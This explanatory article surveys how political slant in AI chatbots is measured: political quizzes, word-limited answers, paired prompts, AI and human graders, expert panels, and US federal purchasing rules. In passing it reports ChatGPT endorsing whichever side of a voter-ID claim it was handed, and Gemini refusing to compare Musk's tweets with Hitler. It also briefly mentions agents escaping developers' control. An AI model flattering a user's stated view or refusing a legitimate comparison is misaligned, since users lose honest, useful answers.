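Political slant is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one political side, as measured by a stated method. Legal protection would help an evaluator least when it judges whether a chatbot leans left or right. The evaluator's own politics are most suspect here, because people who share a model's slant may not notice it.

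### Quizzes that force a choice

The oldest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass, a popular website, lists statements about economic and social issues. The model agrees or disagrees with each one, and a fixed formula turns its answers into a position on a map. The website's creators choose the statements, so they also decide where the centre is. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving such quizzes to seven chatbots. Only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had changed much as politics shifted in Washington.

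Forced choices can exaggerate a slant. Suppose a model explains both sides in 95 of 100 ordinary conversations about the death penalty but has a faint preference for abolishing it. If a quiz only lets it agree or disagree, it could choose abolition all 100 times and appear strongly opposed to the death penalty. Quizzes can also hide how little a model understood the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that the smallest models land near the centre because the content of the statements barely affects their answers.

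Even a capable model that scored exactly zero on a political quiz wouldn't necessarily be neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has argued that the midpoint of such a quiz is neutral.

Rozado compared the language in models' answers with speeches in Congress instead of using quizzes. Every public chatbot he analysed sounded more like Democrats than Republicans. So did base models, which companies haven't yet trained to act as assistants, though by a smaller margin. Vocabulary is only indirect evidence of slant, since a model can use Democrats' phrases while giving both parties' arguments.

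### What a 30-word limit did

A tight word limit can work much like a forced choice. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published in The Washington Post, put political questions from an academic study to several models and told them to answer in 30 words or fewer. A reporter marked whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning ones even more often.

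*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test on two models without its restrictions.

| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeat without any of the Post's style instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
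| Also leaving out questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This rule excludes the question of whether America should conquer territory for its resources, for which the Post had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer. The rule is sensible, but it is another choice that affects the result. The post also calls Trump's complaints about AI a "false narrative", so a sceptical Republican might wonder whether anyone else would have chosen the same cutoff.

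Under the post's stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions still showed at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% failed to give the right's arguments serious treatment. The size of the slant therefore depends heavily on whether slant is defined as leaving out one side or as presenting both and then favouring one.

### Paired requests from opposite sides

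Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares how a model responds to opposing requests. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The model answers each separately. A second model then grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair scores badly.

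Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A model can score high even if many of its individual answers are one-sided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers, so someone who asks for one side's case will often get only that side.

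The comparison wasn't quite equal. Anthropic tested Claude with its public system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on political balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic disclosed this difference and published its prompts and grading instructions, so Stray and colleagues' description of the companies' own tests as proprietary and opaque is unfair to Anthropic in this case.

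Newer Claude models have scored about the same. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model scored within about a percentage point of two earlier models. The company had also slightly changed how it graded answers in unusual formats, which altered the older models' scores a little. An evaluator tracking slant over several years therefore has to keep old answers and regrade them whenever its grading method changes.

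### Graded answers to angry questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) examines how ChatGPT responds to politically slanted questions. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of the immigration questions includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and another includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

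GPT-5 thinking, another OpenAI model, graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing to engage without good reason

The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than strongly conservative ones did.

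OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most people ask about other things. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Both companies chose the questions and supplied the grader. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall objects that a model may be unable to detect a bias it shares with the model it grades, and that the public won't trust a company that evaluates its own models. The timing also invites suspicion, since Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

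Evidence on whether AI graders are biased is mixed. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compares human ratings of 250 news segments with ratings by AI models. The ratings from xAI, OpenAI and Google models each accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the human ratings, so it made little difference which of these companies had built the grader. But Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning and correctly identified only 19% of far-left content and 2% of far-right content.

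Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade some of the response pairs Claude had graded, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces the largest gap between the two models' grades, on Llama 4, partly to GPT-5 passing answers that were polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Graders that agree could still share a bias, as fact-checkers can.

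### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans whether the answers were slanted and in which direction. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. People rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and xAI's the second most. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

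This is unusually good evidence for a shared standard, because Democrats agreed with a finding that Republicans like. It is limited, though, because the researchers chose most of the questions, and the public can judge whether an answer seems slanted but not always whether it is true. Hall discloses that Meta pays him for advice on unrelated matters, and he also advises Forum AI, a company that tests models for slant.

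Stray and colleagues improved on the design by taking 200 prompts from real Reddit posts, many of them angry, and by grouping people by their position on each issue instead of by party. Each of 7,434 Americans rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. They define an answer as neutral if the two sides approve of it about equally and no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. This resembles the scoring behind Community Notes, which also rewards approval from people who usually disagree.

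| Answer | Approval from the conservative side (0 to 1) | Approval from the liberal side (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers had almost no gap in approval between liberals and conservatives, but mainly because liberals liked them less than they liked other models' answers. Both groups preferred the answers with a paragraph for each side to Grok's. Approval of these two-sided answers was also surprisingly close to the roughly 0.75 that people gave answers arguing only their own side. Some participants still objected to any balance, including one who wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin".

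A single left-right score can also miss a slant. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, gave five models 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's election. All five tended to recommend the Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. An American-style left-right test might count that as correctly matching left-wing voters with the left, but Japan's other left-leaning parties would have good reason to object.

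### Experts from both parties

Forum AI thinks ordinary raters know too little to judge an answer about, say, Iran's nuclear programme. *Introducing NewsBench* describes how the company instead had former cabinet officials, members of Congress, journalists and other experts from both parties define a good answer. It then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The judges graded 12,542 answers from four chatbots for accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources.

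Almost a quarter of the answers failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. Random grading mistakes can't easily explain ratios like 16 to 1, because they would add failures in both directions and pull the ratio towards even. The judges could share a political lean, but Grok's result would then be hard to explain unless its answers were further right than the other models'.

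Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's most quoted number, that the chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time. This figure is less useful as a measure of slant because it counts factual errors and poor sources as well as bias. Forum AI's experts also have a credibility problem, since Republicans tend to rate expert panels lower than Democrats do. Forum AI hopes that its experts' judgements will help to train models, in which case it could end up grading models trained to give answers its own panel favours.

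The public rated Grok as one of the most left-leaning models in 2025, but Forum AI's judges found that it leaned right in 2026, so either party could quote the result it preferred. xAI's changes to Grok may account for some of the difference, but the two evaluations also used different questions and graders.

### Neutral and slanted at once

One of Forum AI's examples shows that a chatbot can treat both sides equally without being neutral. Its testers gave each chatbot the statement that voter ID laws protect democracy and the statement that they threaten it. ChatGPT endorsed whichever one it was given. The two answers might count as symmetrical in a test that compares pairs, but Forum AI failed both because neither was neutral.

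Paired answers can also look equal and still favour one side. Suppose one user asks a model for the case for stricter gun laws and another asks for the case against them. Each answer has three paragraphs, four pieces of evidence and one counterargument, so an even-handedness grader passes the pair. A panel of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans rates the same answers from −3 (strongly favours the left) to +3 (strongly favours the right).

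| Answer | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for stricter laws | −1.6 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| Case against stricter laws | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Both answers together | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The panel finds a 0.6-point lean to the left. This could be partly because the first answer opens with murdered children, while the second argues that the laws are expensive to enforce and never mentions a right to self-defence. The two answers contain the same amount of argument, but the second leaves out what gun owners care about most. Anthropic's graders are supposed to consider the strength of the evidence as well as its length, so they might catch some of this, but they could easily fail to notice that an argument is missing.

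The rest of the lean comes from how the two parties use the scale. Republicans rated both answers 0.8 points further left than Democrats did. The lean would have been 0.2 if everyone had used the scale as Democrats did, and 1.0 if everyone had used it as Republicans did. The panel can't settle which is right. Evaluators should publish each party's ratings as well as the result of the paired test, because the average alone hides this disagreement.

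None of these studies tested whether people accept the measurement itself. They show that Democrats and Republicans can agree about many answers when they don't know which model wrote them. Republicans who used Grok every day might be less willing to accept a report that it leaned right, as might Democrats who used ChatGPT if a report found that it leaned left.

### When the evidence favours one side

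A model can treat both parties equally and still mislead its users. For example, in 2024 Gemini declined to say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, an error Google soon fixed. In the Post's test, Gemini offered arguments for and against conquering other countries for their resources.

The LessWrong post argues that accurate answers can score as left-leaning because the evidence on climate change, vaccines and tariffs often conflicts with what many Republicans now say. It cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, who found that training a type of model only to prefer true statements still gave it a modest left-leaning tendency. But an accurate answer can also annoy many Democrats, for example by citing the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the jobs lost to a $15 minimum wage. The post also says that Democrats greatly overstate how often the facts support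 them, and that developers' own political bubble is probably one cause of the slant.

Hall proposes that a model should say plainly what overwhelming evidence shows, but set out the main views where people disagree about values. Stray and colleagues also separated facts from values when they chose their issues. They would ask whether someone favours a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing.

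Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, considers neutrality only one value among several and worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Other scholars told the Post that true neutrality is impossible, because a middle position tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger. Hall partly agrees, saying that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. He has suggested that companies could offer models with different political outlooks so that no company dictates values to everyone, though he worries that people would then hear only what they already believe.

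Separating facts from values seems the most workable of these positions for an evaluator, but it moves the argument to which questions count as settled. A typical user who asks whether tariffs are good is asking both whether they raise prices, which is mostly a factual question, and whether they are worth it, which mostly is not. An evaluator could have a politically mixed panel sort the questions before any model answers them, then grade factual answers for accuracy alone and report results on the disputed questions separately. If a model's slant disappeared when the disputed questions were left out, readers would know that the disagreement was about those questions and not about the grading.

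### What the government asks for

In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, not what companies offer the public. These models must seek the truth and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. Developers must also not build in partisan judgements on purpose, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

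The White House budget office issued purchasing guidance in December 2025. According to Hall's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, from Forum AI, the guidance requires every model that agencies buy to meet the order's two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. The guidance also has agencies ask suppliers for documents about their models and a way for users to report bad answers. Hall observed that agencies had no established way to test for bias.

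A slant test can't easily show that a company broke the rule against deliberate bias, because a lean in the answers doesn't reveal what the developer intended. The base models Rozado tested already leaned left before companies trained them to be assistants. The principles of truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict, since a truthful answer about tariffs may look partisan to an official who supports them.

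There is a reasonable case for the order, since governments routinely specify what they buy and even Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' models. Hall accepts that government can set ground rules, but he objects to officials judging particular answers, which he thinks would lead to the kind of state control of information that the First Amendment forbids. The LessWrong post warns that exaggerated findings of bias could help the president coerce companies into favouring him. Brookings says pressure on chatbots to lean conservative would itself undermine trust.

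Recent events support some of this worry. When the administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military's AI "will not be woke", although the dispute was about autonomous weapons and surveillance. Officials can evidently use accusations of political slant in a dispute about something else. Republicans have reason to worry too, because a Democratic president could keep the order's structure and replace its example with a belief that conservatives hold.

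### Would trust on slant carry over to safety?

An evaluator that measured political slant well might be listened to by people who ignore its other work. A fair test today would often find that popular models lean left. That finding would be especially persuasive coming from a group that conservatives presume to be liberal. It would also give conservatives a practical reason to want the evaluator to exist, as both parties have with the Congressional Budget Office.

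There is little evidence that trust in an evaluator's findings about political slant would spread to its findings about deception or dangerous behaviour. In the election experiments, videos about one state's safeguards hardly changed trust in other states' elections. An evaluator can also be fair about politics without being technically skilled. An experiment could test whether trust spreads by telling some people that an evaluator had found a popular chatbot left-leaning, telling others that it had found another one right-leaning, and then asking everyone whether they believed its report that a third model deceived users.

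Distrust may spread from one part of an evaluator's work to another more easily than trust does, although nobody has tested this for AI evaluators. Republican officials who disputed some of NewsGuard's ratings of news sites attacked the whole company. If METR published a slant score that enraged one party, that party's politicians would have a new reason to dismiss METR's next warning about agents escaping their developers' control. Britain's AI Security Institute avoids this risk by leaving bias and freedom of speech out of its remit.

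Measuring slant is therefore probably a job for an organisation separate from METR, with its own staff and a politically mixed panel. The two would have to be independent in practice, because critics who disliked one would soon discover a shared office or main donor.
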